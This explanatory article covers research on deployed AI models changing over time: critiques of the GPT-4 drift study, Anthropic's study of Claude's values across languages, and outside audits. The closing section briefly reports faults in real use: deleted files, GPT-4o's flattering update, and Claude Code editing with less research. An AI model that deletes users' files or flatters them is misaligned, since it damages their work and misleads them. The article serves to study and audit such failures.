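In 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the versions from March and June. For the study's first edition, they asked GPT-4 about 500 prime numbers. The March version called 97.6% of them prime and the June version only 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

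Every number in the original test was prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports a test on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The article concludes that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

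Chen and colleagues then revised the study. AI as Normal Technology describes the revision as a response to the critique. The table shows GPT-4's results, starting with the original test.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The same, without a request to reason step by step | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Code that runs exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
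| Code that runs after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |

Including composites reduces the fall in accuracy from 95 points to 33. The critics had found no real difference, probably because their composites were harder. They excluded numbers with any factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version recognised many of these composites, about 70% if its results on primes were the same as in the first edition. The June version got 99.8% of them right by calling almost every number composite.

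Most of the remaining drop in accuracy appeared only when the prompt included a request for step-by-step reasoning. The June version did not follow this request, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to 4. Without the request, accuracy fell by about 9 points instead of 33.

The code result also depended on formatting. The June version added marks around its code that stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed them, the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The formatting was still a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only and a product that ran the answers directly would have broken. But the 10% figure measures whether the model followed that instruction, and is weak evidence of how well it could program.

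Formatting can also exaggerate an improvement. On questions that a separate program answered with GPT-4's help, the score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the program couldn't read.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would be a common factor in many of these results. In one test, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version put its answer in square brackets as requested but began it with a capital letter. Worse instruction-following is a useful description of the pattern, but it doesn't explain what in the training caused the decline. OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed, so the researchers could compare only the two versions' outputs.

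### Claude's values in twenty languages

Anthropic has measured another difference in real use but doesn't yet know its cause. Its *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) examines 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample is divided equally among three models and 20 languages. It comes from two weeks in May, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*.

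For each conversation, Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its answers had expressed. The researchers then summarised the values that tended to appear together in four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, for example by affirming people's ideas, and the most rigour in English and Russian, for example by challenging their assumptions. Someone who asked about a business plan in Hindi might come away more optimistic than someone who asked about the same plan in Russian.

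The differences between models show roughly how large such effects are. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in values.

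The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. This makes the comparison fairer, but people who write in different languages may still ask for different things in ways the labels miss. The labels also came from Claude, which might read ordinary politeness in one language as special warmth. Translating the same requests into every language, and having fluent speakers check the translations and the labels, would reduce these doubts.

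Anthropic suggests that the differences may come from its training data, since some languages have much more data than others and a larger share of it may be professional writing. It hasn't tested this by changing the data, and it hasn't decided whether the differences are a fault. If a good answer should be equally frank in every language, language counts as style here and the answers should match. If speakers of different languages expect different kinds of advice, some of the variation is appropriate.

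### What outsiders can check

These reports cover real use, and some of the faults they describe caused harm, such as deleted files. They also show problems that laboratory tests can miss. The companies' own evaluations had found nothing seriously wrong before GPT-4o's flattering update or before either of the declines in Claude.

The companies also choose what to publish, and they have more reason to describe a fault once they have found its cause and fixed it. So investigations probably succeed less often than the published cases suggest. The Codex report and the language study are useful partly because they leave questions unanswered.

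The goblin case shows how little outsiders can learn without a company's data. Journalists had noticed the odd instruction in Codex, and Gizmodo asked OpenAI about it but got no reply. In a forum discussion, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, one person blamed a corrupted software environment, and another wondered whether the model had called a few programming bugs "gremlins". A third spent a few minutes trying to get GPT-5.5 to mention goblins and failed. None of them could see the main clue, that two-thirds of the mentions came from one personality.

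Users' reports are more informative when they draw on their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code. She found that the model had begun to edit code sooner, after less research, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings match the symptoms in Anthropic's account fairly well, although that account doesn't confirm every claim she made. From her records alone, she could tell that something had changed, but not whether the cause was a lower reasoning setting or a bug that deleted earlier reasoning.

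Anthropic has also let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, pursue their own questions using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes this is the first time outsiders have run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. With similar access at OpenAI, outsiders could check the figures for the Nerdy personality. To check whether that personality's reward caused the goblins, they would also need the training records and a way to retrain the model without that reward.
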